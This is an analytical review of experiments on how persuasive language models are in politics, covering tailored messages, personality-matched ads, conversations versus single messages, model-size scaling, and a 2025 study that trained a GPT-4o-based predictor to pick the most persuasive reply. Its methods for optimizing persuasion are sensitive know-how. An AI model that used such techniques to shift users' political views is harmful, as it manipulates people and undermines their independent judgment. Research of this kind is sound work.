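Across the four issues, the generic messages did better than the accurately targeted ones by 1.37 points (P = 0.226). As in the debate study, a P value above 0.05 isn't evidence that the two work equally well.

Converting the P value back into a standard error, as above for the debate study's correction, gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for the gain from personalization. To show that two messages are equivalent, a researcher would decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, say anything under one point, and then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. This interval extends past that limit at its lower end, where a tailored message would have less than half the effect of a generic one.

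The upper end of the interval, a gain of 0.8 points, is about an eighth of the generic message's effect. If tailoring with GPT-4 had matched the 70% advantage that Tappin and colleagues found for ads targeted on one attribute, the gain would have been 4.3 points, far outside the interval. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence against a large average gain from this way of tailoring messages, but it can't rule out a small one.

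The pooled P value also depends on whether the four issues are treated as the only ones of interest or as a sample of a wider set. In the first case, a precision-weighted average of the four gaps favors the generic messages by about 1.4 points, with a standard error near 0.6. This uses the standard errors implied by each issue's P value, which are mostly between 1.1 and 1.4 points. The pooled P value is then below 0.05, which would make accurately targeted messages significantly worse than generic ones.

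But this calculation treats the four issues as the only ones of interest. The gaps range from 1.65 points in favor of tailoring to 4.65 points against it, which is more variation than chance would normally produce. If the issues are a sample of the many a campaign might choose, the average gap is much less certain, and P is about 0.25, close to the published value. An average gain of much more than a point looks unlikely on either calculation. Whether tailoring does harm seems to depend on the issue.

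Personalization could also help on some issues. For digital privacy alone, the interval for the gain runs from about −0.7 to +4.0 points. Tappin and colleagues found that the benefit of targeting differed a lot between two policies, so it may be a mistake to look for a single figure for the gain from personalization.

### What false targeting can show

Hackenburg and Margetts included the false targeting group mainly to check whether any advantage of targeting came from the fit between message and reader. If accurately targeted messages had beaten generic ones by 3 points, the cause might have been fit or something about targeted writing in general, such as a more personal tone or more concrete examples. If messages targeted using false facts about the reader had done equally well, fit could not have been the cause.

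Accurately targeted messages did not outperform the generic message, but the accuracy of the targeting can still matter. On NATO, accurately targeted messages had an effect of 5.62 points, compared with 0.96 for falsely targeted ones. False targeting is also a practical risk because campaign databases contain errors and out-of-date entries.

Comparing accurately targeted messages with falsely targeted ones can't show that personalization is worth doing, because the whole difference may come from bad matches making messages less persuasive. On NATO, accurately targeted messages beat falsely targeted ones by a highly significant 4.66 points. An experiment with only those two conditions could easily have led to the conclusion that personalization works. But a generic message was more persuasive than either, beating accurate targeting by 2.75 points.

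The pooled difference between accurate and false targeting is 1.71 points, with an interval from about −0.6 to +4.1. This difference is not significant, so the experiment as a whole doesn't establish how much the accuracy of the targeting matters.

### More facts, and different facts

To test whether GPT-4 needed more information to write a convincing message, Hackenburg and Margetts estimated how much the effect changed with each additional fact about the reader. The average change across the issues was 0.13 points (P = 0.20). The estimates for individual issues were 0.37 points for sanctions on China, 0.35 for digital privacy, 0.06 for renewable energy and −0.27 for NATO, and none was significant.

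The interval around 0.13 runs from about −0.07 to +0.33 per fact. Over the eight steps from one fact to nine, that range becomes a loss of about half a point to a gain of 2.6 points. The researchers also compared the two groups directly, without assuming that each fact adds the same amount, and messages tailored to nine facts were not significantly better than those tailored to one (P = 0.805).

Messages that used the reader's party were about as persuasive as messages that used age or location, and a joint test found no significant difference among the ten facts (P = 0.689). The researchers tested each fact separately, so they can't say whether combining facts, such as age and gender, works better than using either alone.

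Tailored messages had a larger effect on people aged 46 or older than on younger people. The researchers found no such difference by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. Because they tested six traits, the age difference could easily be due to chance and needs confirmation.

After stating their opinions, participants guessed who would find the message most persuasive. Those in the accurate targeting group were 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read a generic message to say it would appeal to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves, a small difference given that GPT-4 was meant to tailor the messages to them. They were also 3 points more likely to think an AI had written the message.

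### Why tailoring may have failed

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. One is that this kind of microtargeting is a weak strategy. The best case for a policy may rest on features that appeal to almost everyone, in which case knowing the reader's age or party doesn't help the writer choose a better argument.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 doesn't know what particular groups think. The researchers cite an evaluation of nine language models on the opinions of 22 US demographic groups. No model matched the groups' real opinions, even when told to answer as a member of the group. A model that is wrong about what young Republicans think, for example, would tailor its message to views they don't hold.

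The paper's remaining explanation is that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model using human ratings of its answers, may push the model towards the most common view in each group. GPT-4 could then be right about the average Democrat and still write something that most individual Democrats find clichéd or off-putting.

The results fit some of these explanations better than others but don't settle the question. If appeals to almost everyone were the only explanation, tailored messages should have done about as well as generic ones, unless the tailoring took up space that a better argument could have used. They did clearly worse on two issues, which suggests that the tailoring itself made the messages less persuasive. GPT-4 must also have made some use of the facts about its readers, because on NATO the message based on true facts did much better than the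 one based on false facts. Stereotyped writing is consistent with both findings, but the researchers didn't test for it, and a reader who recognized a stereotype might not have said so.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion and deception by Jones and Bergen (2024), describes an earlier experiment in which Hackenburg and others had language models write as supporters of different parties. The messages shifted opinion, but no more among readers who shared the politics the model had adopted than among others. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* includes a study in which simulated users predicted that personalized chatbots would do much more for environmentally friendly behavior than ordinary ones, but real participants showed no significant difference. A model can be wrong about what will persuade a type of person, so its predictions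 need to be tested on people.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that their results may be a lower bound on what language models can do with personal facts, since they tested only one model and one way of prompting it. This is reasonable if GPT-4's limitations kept tailoring from helping, but less convincing if the best argument for a policy is usually the same for everyone, because a better model would then write better generic messages too. A later PNAS experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no evidence that tailored messages were more persuasive than a single generic one.

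### The exchange with Teeny and Matz

In October 2024, PNAS published a letter responding to the study, along with the researchers' reply. Jacob Teeny, a marketing professor at Northwestern University, and Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School wrote the letter, titled *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*. According to *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), Teeny and others had already proposed in 2021 that researchers study when microtargeting works rather than if it does, because the evidence on whether it worked was so mixed.

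In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) describe the letter as a warning not to treat their experiment as conclusive evidence that generative AI can't make personalized persuasion more effective. They agree and say they never drew that conclusion. They claim instead that microtargeting with current models is "clearly not guaranteed" to make messages more persuasive, and that it may require richer data and more complex methods than many people expected.

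Hackenburg and Margetts report two objections from Teeny and Matz. The first is that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough. Hackenburg and Margetts accept this, since their own data showed only slight signs of personalization. The second is that the experiment used "simple sociodemographics" and not the "rich psychological characteristics" of Teeny and Matz's own research, so a null result was to be expected. Hackenburg and Margetts call this "puzzling". They reply that decades of political science have shown that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes and how people receive messages. Campaigns also have these facts about voters, but seldom have personality scores.

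This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a fact about someone can predict their opinions very well without predicting which argument will persuade them. Party affiliation probably predicts support for NATO quite well, but as in the road-charge example, knowing it helps a writer only if Republicans and Democrats respond best to different arguments.

The point about availability is stronger, though it concerns what campaigns can do today, not what would work with better data. It may also weaken over time. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* cites research in which a computer judged people's personalities from 300 Facebook likes more accurately than their spouses did. In the Oxford interview, Hackenburg acknowledged that consultancies and large technology companies can hold estimates of people's personalities and records of what they read online. He doubted that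 these more intimate facts would bring significant gains if the basic ones brought none, but said researchers should test this.

### Ads matched to openness

In their reply, Hackenburg and Margetts single out two studies as examples of work that did not measure attitude change. Both found an advantage for messages matched to the reader's personality. One is *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky published in PNAS Nexus in January 2024. It focused on openness to experience, the "Big Five" personality trait that describes how much a person prefers new experiences to familiar ones.

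Two of their four studies used ten real political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK. A machine learning model estimated from each ad's text how much it would appeal to open people. Participants (440 in the first study and about 800 in the second) rated how persuasive all ten ads seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then took a personality test. The researchers calculated the mismatch between each person and each ad as

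mismatch = | z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness) |,

where z expresses a score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. A very open person who reads a very traditional ad has a large mismatch. Each additional unit lowered the rating by 0.07 in one study and 0.08 in the other, and both results were highly significant.

In the other two studies, with about 800 participants each, language models rewrote the ads, GPT-3 in the first and ChatGPT in the second. Each model wrote one version of each ad for people high in openness and one for people low in it, and participants saw one of the two at random. With GPT-3, the effect of mismatch was −0.01 and just missed significance (P = 0.057). With ChatGPT it was −0.03, which was significant but less than half the effect found with the original ads. According to the researchers' scoring model, the two versions differed in openness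 by only 0.07 SD on average across all the ads GPT-3 rewrote, and by 0.51 SD across ChatGPT's. The researchers showed participants only the ten pairs from each model that differed most.

The analysis compares ads that fit the reader better with ads that fit worse, although the paper's abstract describes the tailored ads as more effective than "nonpersonalized" ones. As the NATO result shows, a generic message might have beaten both the better-fitting and the worse-fitting ads. The researchers call the effects "rather small" but argue that they could still matter in a close election when applied to very large numbers of people. They had planned to sort the ads into two types but switched to a continuous score after preregistering. The planned analyses, reported in the supplement, mostly agree with the published ones.

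Some of the same researchers later tested whether a warning would protect readers. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) compared targeted and untargeted political ads with and without a popup that told people about the targeting. The popup did not eliminate the targeted ads' persuasive advantage.

### Ads matched to personality and moral values

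Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested more traits and more kinds of message. They ran seven studies with 1,788 participants. That total includes 297 people twice because they returned for the last study. GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote ads for iPhones, Nike sneakers and a weekend in Rome, messages encouraging exercise, and political speeches in favor of climate action. The instructions were short, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic".

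In the first study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads, one written for people high in a personality trait and one for people low in it, and marked on a scale which ad was more effective for them. On average, people one standard deviation higher in extraversion leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the extraverted ad. Results were similar for openness (0.36) and conscientiousness (0.29), but not for agreeableness. A replication with 471 people found the same pattern with smaller coefficients, between 0.16 and 0.29 for those three traits. Telling some of these participants beforehand that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities didn't significantly change the results.

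This kind of scale measures which of two ads a person prefers, but not whether either ad would change their opinion of the phone.

The later studies came closer to testing persuasion. In one, 192 people rated iPhone ads one at a time and said what they would pay. Those one standard deviation higher in extraversion offered $33 more for the phone in the ad tailored to extraverts. In a preregistered study of 320 people, each participant saw only one iPhone ad and one climate speech, so they could not compare differently tailored versions of either. People still rated messages matched to them as more effective, by about a quarter of a standard deviation for both, but their willingness to buy or donate did not differ significantly.

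Only the last of the seven studies compared personalized ads with generic ones. Matz and colleagues already knew the personalities of its 297 participants, so they had ChatGPT write ads for each person's most distinctive trait. ChatGPT also wrote the generic ads, without any mention of a trait. On a seven-point scale, people rated the personalized Rome ad 0.43 points higher than others rated the generic one (0.31 SD). They were also willing to spend $117 more on the trip, though the interval is very wide, from about $7 to $226. For sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, and neither was significant.

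Comparing personalized ads with a generic one gives better evidence for personalization than comparing matched and mismatched ads, but length can still affect the result. Matz and colleagues' published examples include one generic Rome ad and three personalized ones, all noticeably longer, so some of the advantage could come from the extra detail. Hackenburg and Margetts avoided this problem by asking for about 200 words every time.

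Across the seven studies, 30 of 33 estimated effects pointed in the expected direction and 20 were significant. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the effect comes from matched messages doing better and how much from mismatched ones doing worse. They also report that when they gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness instead of combining them into a single appeal. GPT-4 may have handled the nine demographic facts in the PNAS study in a similar way, which would help explain why nine worked no better than one.

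### Changed opinions and persuasive-seeming messages

The studies used different facts and measured different outcomes. Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for a policy, while in the other two studies people mostly rated how persuasive a message seemed.

| Study | Facts about the reader | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political facts | Generic message | Support for a policy | 1.37 points worse, not significant |
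| *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* | Openness | Ads that fit less well | Rated persuasiveness | Small advantage, not significant with GPT-3 |
| Matz and colleagues, first six studies | One trait or moral value, or political ideology | Differently tailored messages | Ratings, and stated willingness to pay or donate | Advantage for most traits in ratings, less consistent for money |
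| Matz and colleagues, last study | One personality trait | Generic ad | Ratings and stated willingness to pay | Advantage for Rome, not significant for sneakers |

Simchon and his co-authors defend their use of persuasiveness ratings with a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions. At that level, ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes or intentions. Jones and Bergen cite other work that found a relatively weak link between perceived and actual effectiveness. Ratings may be especially unreliable for testing tailored messages, since a message in a reader's preferred style may seem persuasive mainly because it is pleasant to read.

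Jones and Bergen consider it premature to conclude that psychological facts about readers make messages more persuasive and demographic facts don't, because the two groups of studies differ in too many other ways. The demographic study used policy issues, measured attitudes and compared tailored messages with generic ones. The personality studies used many consumer products, relied on ratings and mostly compared matched messages with mismatched ones. Any of these differences could explain the contrasting results. To isolate the effect of the type of information, researchers would have to give one model both kinds of facts about the same people, add a generic message of equal length, and measure opinions on the same issues.

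Teeny still expects psychological information to be more useful. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), he suggests that demographic facts may be too broad to help much. An advertiser who knows that someone likes science fiction, for instance, might offer them a fantasy film when they can't stand dragons and elves. The article reports on his review with Matz, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), which classifies experiments by the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the personalization and how the message reaches people. The classification is useful for comparing studies but doesn't show which kind of information works better.

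A newer paper, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), suggests that personalizing messages with broad facts can sometimes help. Its experiments repeated the comparison of generic, accurately personalized and falsely personalized messages, using appeals for cancer charities written as short social media posts by people or by GPT-4.5. The personalization used only age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. Participants in two studies, 658 in one and 642 in the other, rated the posts and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. False personalization hurt persuasion in the first study, and personalization helped in the second. The false profiles in the first study reversed the reader's gender, politics and religiosity, a more extreme mismatch than a single wrong fact. Unlike the ratings, the donations were decisions about real money,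 though the amounts were small.

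## PNAS experiments on conversation and on model size

The debate study tested only conversations, and Hackenburg and Margetts tested only single messages, so comparing the two studies can't show whether talking with a language model changes opinions more than reading what it writes. In May 2025, PNAS published an experiment that tested both formats. An experiment published there in March tested whether a model's size affects how persuasive it is.

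### Why a conversation might persuade more

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by Lisa Argyle and six colleagues at Brigham Young University, tests the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo set out in 1986. "Elaboration" is the mental effort someone puts into thinking about a message. People who put in a lot of effort weigh the arguments, ask questions and think of objections, while those who put in little rely on shortcuts, such as how confident the speaker sounds. According to the theory, effortful thinking changes opinions more and for longer.

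A conversation should then persuade people more than a leaflet does, because they have to think about an argument to reply to it. But people with strong views often use that effort to find counterarguments, which can work against the persuader.

Motivational interviewing, a counseling method, is meant to avoid this. The interviewer offers no reasons to change and instead asks questions that help people find their own. For example, an interviewer might ask someone who wants less immigration about an immigrant they admire, then reflect the answer back to them.

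Argyle and colleagues predicted that a generic message would have the smallest effect, followed by a personalized message, then a conversation in which GPT-4 argues its case, and that a motivational interview would have the largest.

This ranking is hard to test with human persuaders. People need time to tailor a message, and in conversation they bring their own manner and some social pressure, so the treatments differ in more than personalization or effort. GPT-4 could deliver every treatment inside the same online survey, in much the same tone.

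### Four treatments and two controls

The researchers ran two preregistered studies in May 2024. The first, with 1,862 people, was about immigration. The second, with 1,819, covered questions such as whether the government should do more to keep teachers' political views out of the classroom. The samples roughly matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity and had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so they were more balanced than the Prolific samples in the other experiments.

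| Treatment | What GPT-4 did | Had facts about the participant | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | Wrote one message with the strongest case it could make | No | Smallest |
| Personalized message | Wrote one message for that participant | Yes | Third largest |
| Argument | Argued its case over six turns | Yes | Second largest |
| Motivational interview | Asked questions over six turns, without adding arguments | Yes | Largest |

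GPT-4 also had the participant's background in both kinds of conversation, so the effect of conversation alone is the difference between the argument and the personalized message. The difference between the argument and the generic message also includes the effect of personalization.

One control group had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 about board games, and the other read a message about board games. The researchers compared the two to check whether chatting with an AI changes people's answers even when the chat isn't about politics. The chat made no significant difference, so they combined the groups, as planned. In each study, each treatment had a little over 300 people, and the combined control group had about twice as many.

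GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own view. Participants who started out neutral were supposed to get a random side, but a programming error gave all of them in the immigration study the case for more immigration. The error affected all the groups alike, so it doesn't bias the comparisons between them. The researchers corrected it for the second study.

Participants answered the same three questions about the issue before and after the treatment. Comparing their changes with those in the control groups makes the estimates much more precise, because people's views on immigration vary much more than the amount those views shift in ten minutes. If participants had answered only once, and the standard deviation were 25 points as in the road-charge example, a study with 310 people per group would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5.6 points. By measuring each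 person's change, Argyle and colleagues could detect differences of 1.5 to 2 points.

### Neither personalization nor conversation clearly helped

Relative to the control group, the treatments moved people towards GPT-4's side by 0.05 to 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5% to 4% of the scale's width. All four treatments had significant effects on both issues, except for the motivational interview on immigration.

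Contrary to the predicted ranking, the generic message, the personalized message and the argument had similar effects. The motivational interview, which was predicted to do best, was often the weakest and least consistent.

The article gives two figures for the smallest difference between treatments that the design could detect, 2 points in the introduction and about 1.5 in the results. Neither is small compared with the effects themselves. If a generic message moves opinion by 3 points, a personalized one would have to do 50% better to produce a difference of 1.5 points and 67% better to produce one of 2 points. Tappin and colleagues' 70% advantage for targeted ads would have been about 2.1 points, so the experiment had a good chance of finding a gain that large, but it could easily have missed a gain of 30%, or 0.9 points.

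Argyle and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that any such gain would be smaller than researchers usually expect from theories of personalization and elaboration. That seems right. Their result also agrees with that of Hackenburg and Margetts, whose experiment suggested that personalization was unlikely to add more than about a point.

The researchers also checked what GPT-4 had written. They used software to convert each participant's text into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. When plotted, the texts clustered by treatment, so GPT-4 had followed its instructions. They then had GPT-4o summarize the main argument of each text in a sentence and plotted the summaries, which overlapped almost completely between treatments, apart from the expected difference between liberal and conservative arguments.

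They take this as a sign of a clean experiment, since the treatments changed how GPT-4 presented its case but not how good the case was. It also suggests why personalization did not help. If GPT-4 made the same basic case to everyone and only changed the presentation, there was little to gain from knowing the reader. But a one-sentence summary leaves out examples and emphasis, so the personalized messages may have differed in ways the plot can't show.

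The experiment tests only part of the elaboration theory. Participants answered the questions right after the treatment, so the results can't show whether opinions changed in conversation last longer. The test also depends on a conversation making people think harder than a message does. Participants in a paid survey may have read the single message carefully anyway, in which case six turns of chat would have added little effort. The conversations also lasted only a few minutes at most.

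Argyle and colleagues list other conditions in which the theories might still hold, including longer or repeated conversations, participants who care more about the topic, and conversations with another person. But they put the burden of proof on anyone who finds that one of these works, because existing theories don't explain why it should work when a short conversation doesn't.

The results were similar for people who started with liberal, conservative and neutral views, although liberals moved further on schools than on immigration. The treatments did not differ significantly within any of these groups. This is weak evidence that the ranking is the same for everyone, because some groups were small. Only 49 to 68 liberals received each treatment in the study on schools.

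### Votes and respect for opponents

After the treatment, participants said how likely they would be to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for. The effects were about as large as those on opinions, and again every treatment had one except the motivational interview on immigration. The researchers call this question an imperfect proxy for behavior. The candidate was imaginary and had no party, and in an actual election people also know the candidate's party. Argyle and colleagues kept strong cues about the sender's group out of the messages because research suggested that political information persuades people mainly when such cues are absent.

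They also measured "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to see people on the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect. Although participants had just moved a little closer to their opponents on the issue, reciprocity rose significantly only after the two kinds of conversation about schools.

The researchers suggest this happened because tolerance of diversity was itself one of GPT-4's main arguments in those conversations. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so a new experiment would have to test it. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found the reverse pattern, in which help from a language model made political conversations more respectful without changing anyone's position.

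### Twenty-four models and 720 messages

Even if GPT-4 gains little from personal facts or conversation, a more capable model might write better arguments. Developers have usually made language models more capable by making them larger, with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much more persuasive larger models are.

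The researchers tested 24 models. Twenty-two had publicly available parameters and came from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon), with sizes from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Their sizes are not public, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each as a cautious lower limit.

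Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy positions, for a total of 720 messages across all models. The positions included work requirements for Medicaid, abolishing the electoral college and tighter border restrictions. The researchers chose issues on which an earlier experiment had measurably changed opinions and on which neither party's supporters were already near the top or bottom of the scale. This avoids the problem that Hackenburg and Margetts had with renewable energy, but it may also make the average effect larger than on a typical issue.

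In April and May 2024, 25,982 people on Prolific gave their opinion on one of the positions, on a scale from 0 to 100. A fifth of them saw no message, 5% read a message written by a person, and the rest read one written by a language model. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the two largest open models each had about 2,400 readers. The 14 smallest models had about 350 each, so their individual results are much less precise.

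### The logarithmic curve

The preregistered analysis fits a line to the effect of each model against the natural logarithm of its size. The slope is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.87), so the effect grows by 1.26 points each time the logarithm rises by one. This is easier to understand as a multiple of the model's size:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(new size / old size).

Doubling a model's size gives 1.26 × 0.693, or about 0.9 points. Making it ten times as large gives 1.26 × 2.303, or about 2.9 points, with an interval of 1.5 to 4.3.

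The returns diminish because each further gain of the same size takes more parameters. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, an increase of 63 billion, adds 2.9 points. The next 2.9 points take another 630 billion, and the 2.9 after that take another 6.3 trillion.

The researchers report an effect of 5.77 points for a model of average size, which they give as 37.9 billion parameters. That size looks like an ordinary average, but the regression is centered on the average of the logarithms, which corresponds to a much smaller model. If the 5.77 points did belong to a model with 37.9 billion parameters, the regression line would imply that the smallest model moved readers 2.2 points in the wrong direction. The line's slope is therefore safer to use than its level.

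Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the best models of the time were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. That doesn't follow from the slope, which predicts a gain of 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in size. This is half the average effect, and few campaigns would consider it slight. Between 7 billion and 300 billion parameters, the predicted gain is 4.7 points.

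Comparisons between individual models provide better support. Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. But Qwen1.5-7B had only about 350 readers. If the answers had a standard deviation of 25, the confidence interval for such a difference would extend nearly 3 points in each direction. The comparisons suggest that a good small model can come close to a much larger one, but they can't show that the two are equally persuasive.

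### Straight line or ceiling

The June 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, reported both a "log scaling law" and an "imminent ceiling" on the gains from larger models. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, though, since each tenfold increase in model size adds the same number of points. The published article no longer calls the relation a law, and says that researchers "may soon reach an effective ceiling" for single messages.

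It also compares the logarithmic curve with four others. The log-logistic curve fits best. It is S-shaped, so persuasiveness rises with model size and then levels off. The choice of curve greatly affects predictions for larger models. The log-logistic curve predicts that, compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would be less than 1 point more persuasive and one with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. Extending the preregistered line gives gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points. A power law, another of the curves, gives a gain of perhaps 5 points.

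The data don't distinguish these curves nearly as well. The researchers fitted each curve with one model left out at a time and measured how well it predicted the result for that model. The average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. The log-logistic curve has a clearer lead on the Akaike information criterion, another measure of fit, but is only just ahead of the logarithmic one on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes complexity more heavily.

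The evidence for a ceiling also depends on the two models of unknown size. If they have 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports claimed about GPT-4, that evidence is stronger, because even more parameters produced the same persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the comparison of curves and describe it as exploratory. A flattening curve is the better guess, but a gain of several points from much larger models would not be very surprising.

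### Coherence and staying on topic

The best argument for a ceiling rests on why the larger models did better. The researchers gave each message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Two of them rated 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the ratings. GPT-4 matched the final human ratings 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to rate all the messages.

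This "task completion" score was the only feature that significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Length, readability, vocabulary variety, and moral and emotional language did not. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 were not persuasive, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3.

An invented example shows why a small drop in the score can matter so much. Suppose each message moves readers 6 points towards the side it argues for, and a small model argues for the wrong side in 5 of its 30 messages. The model's score is still 2.83, but those 5 messages move readers 6 points the wrong way, which cuts the average effect from 6 points to 4.

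When the researchers adjusted for task completion, model size no longer had a significant effect. Larger models may therefore have been more persuasive mainly because they followed the instructions more reliably. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect task completion scores, so larger models can't become more persuasive by improving on this measure.

Part of the slope of 1.26 comes from tiny models that often wrote incoherent text. The smallest, Pythia-70M, wrote so badly that 2.17% of its readers left the study, compared with 0.52% overall. The slope remains when the researchers exclude that model. Once a model writes coherently, extra size seems to add much less.

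The explanation is still uncertain. The researchers did not assign task completion at random, and because it rises with model size, it may stand in for some other, unmeasured ability of larger models. They advise readers to treat the conclusion as tentative. The score also doesn't measure the quality of an argument, since any message gets 3 points if it is legible, stays on topic and argues for the intended side.

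### The human benchmark

The human messages, one for each issue, came from an earlier experiment by Tappin and others. Researchers had written them, and that experiment had shown that they were persuasive. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than these messages, and several small models were about as persuasive.

This is a harder test than the strangers writing under a time limit in the debate study, but the benchmark rests on only ten messages. The effects of the language models' messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across messages, even after the analysis allowed for differences between models and issues. If human messages vary as much, the average of ten could be off by about a point (3.4 / √10) because of which ten the researchers used. They would probably not have detected a model that was one point more persuasive than people.

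The benchmark also doesn't represent the best people can do. Professional campaigners test many messages and keep the ones that work. A fair comparison with them would let the language models do the same.

### What the curve can't predict

Hackenburg and colleagues expect their results to hold for single political messages written by models that were not trained to persuade and know nothing about the reader. A larger model might have an advantage over smaller ones if any of these conditions were relaxed. For example, it might be better at keeping track of a long conversation or at using facts about the person it is talking to, and a 200-word message would not reveal either ability.

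Training is the most important of these limits. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers trained all 22 open models to follow instructions using the same 10,000 examples. This is a sensible design, but the resulting curve shows only the effect of changing size while later training stays the same. Models released since 2024 also differ in how developers trained them after the initial stage, so size alone is a poor guide to how persuasive they are. The researchers say their estimated maximum of about 12 points could be higher for models trained specifically for persuasion.

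Their pilot study, with 2,325 participants, also suggests that ordinary training of this kind takes few resources. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples from each of three public datasets, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between these versions and Meta's own, much more extensively trained version. None of these versions was trained to persuade. Hackenburg and others later tested training for persuasion in a much larger experiment on conversations. He said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that such training could make very small, widely available models as persuasive as huge commercial ones.

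## Larger experiments since 2025

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, about twice as many people as in the PNAS experiments of 2024 and 2025 combined. The experiments tested training for persuasion, along with almost everything that earlier studies had tested one at a time, including the use of personal facts, conversation and model size. Other large experiments have since compared newer models with campaign videos, champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

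### 91,000 conversations about British politics

Participants rated their support for a political position on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. They then chatted with a language model that tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants held more than 91,000 conversations on 707 issues.

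The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. Software randomly chose the model, one of eight sets of instructions, and whether the model received personal facts about the participant, so the researchers could estimate how much each affected persuasion. On average across conditions, the model moved people 9.4 points towards its side.

| What changed | Compared with | Gain in points (95% confidence interval) |
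|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 | A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | A 200-word message by GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Open models that picked the most promising of several replies | The same models without this step | 2.32 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | Instructions only to be as persuasive as possible | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Ten times the computing power in training | | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
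| Personal facts about the participant | No personal facts | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

Conversations were 41% more persuasive than single messages with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reported no clear gain from conversation, but its experiment could easily have missed a gain of this relative size. The experiment was large enough to detect a gain of 3 points, but its treatments had effects of only about 3 points, much smaller than those of the UK conversations, and 41% to 52% of that is 1.2 to 1.6 points. Its conversations were also shorter, which may have reduced the gain.

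### Model size and later training

The estimate of 1.59 points for a tenfold increase in computing power is based on all the models that the researchers had not trained to persuade. The PNAS experiment with 24 models found 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. The two figures aren't directly comparable because computing power also depends on how much text a model trains on. A curve that could flatten did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line, so these data show no ceiling.

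Model size had a larger effect when the models were trained the same way. Among open models that the researchers had given identical chat training, a tenfold increase in size added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, the same increase added 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.76 points and the August 2024 version by 8.62, although outsiders believe the two are the same size. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), which are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points, slightly more than the 3.19 that Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. This is only one pair of models, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough about their training to determine what caused the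 difference.

The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. In the simpler one, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which was not significant. In the other, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

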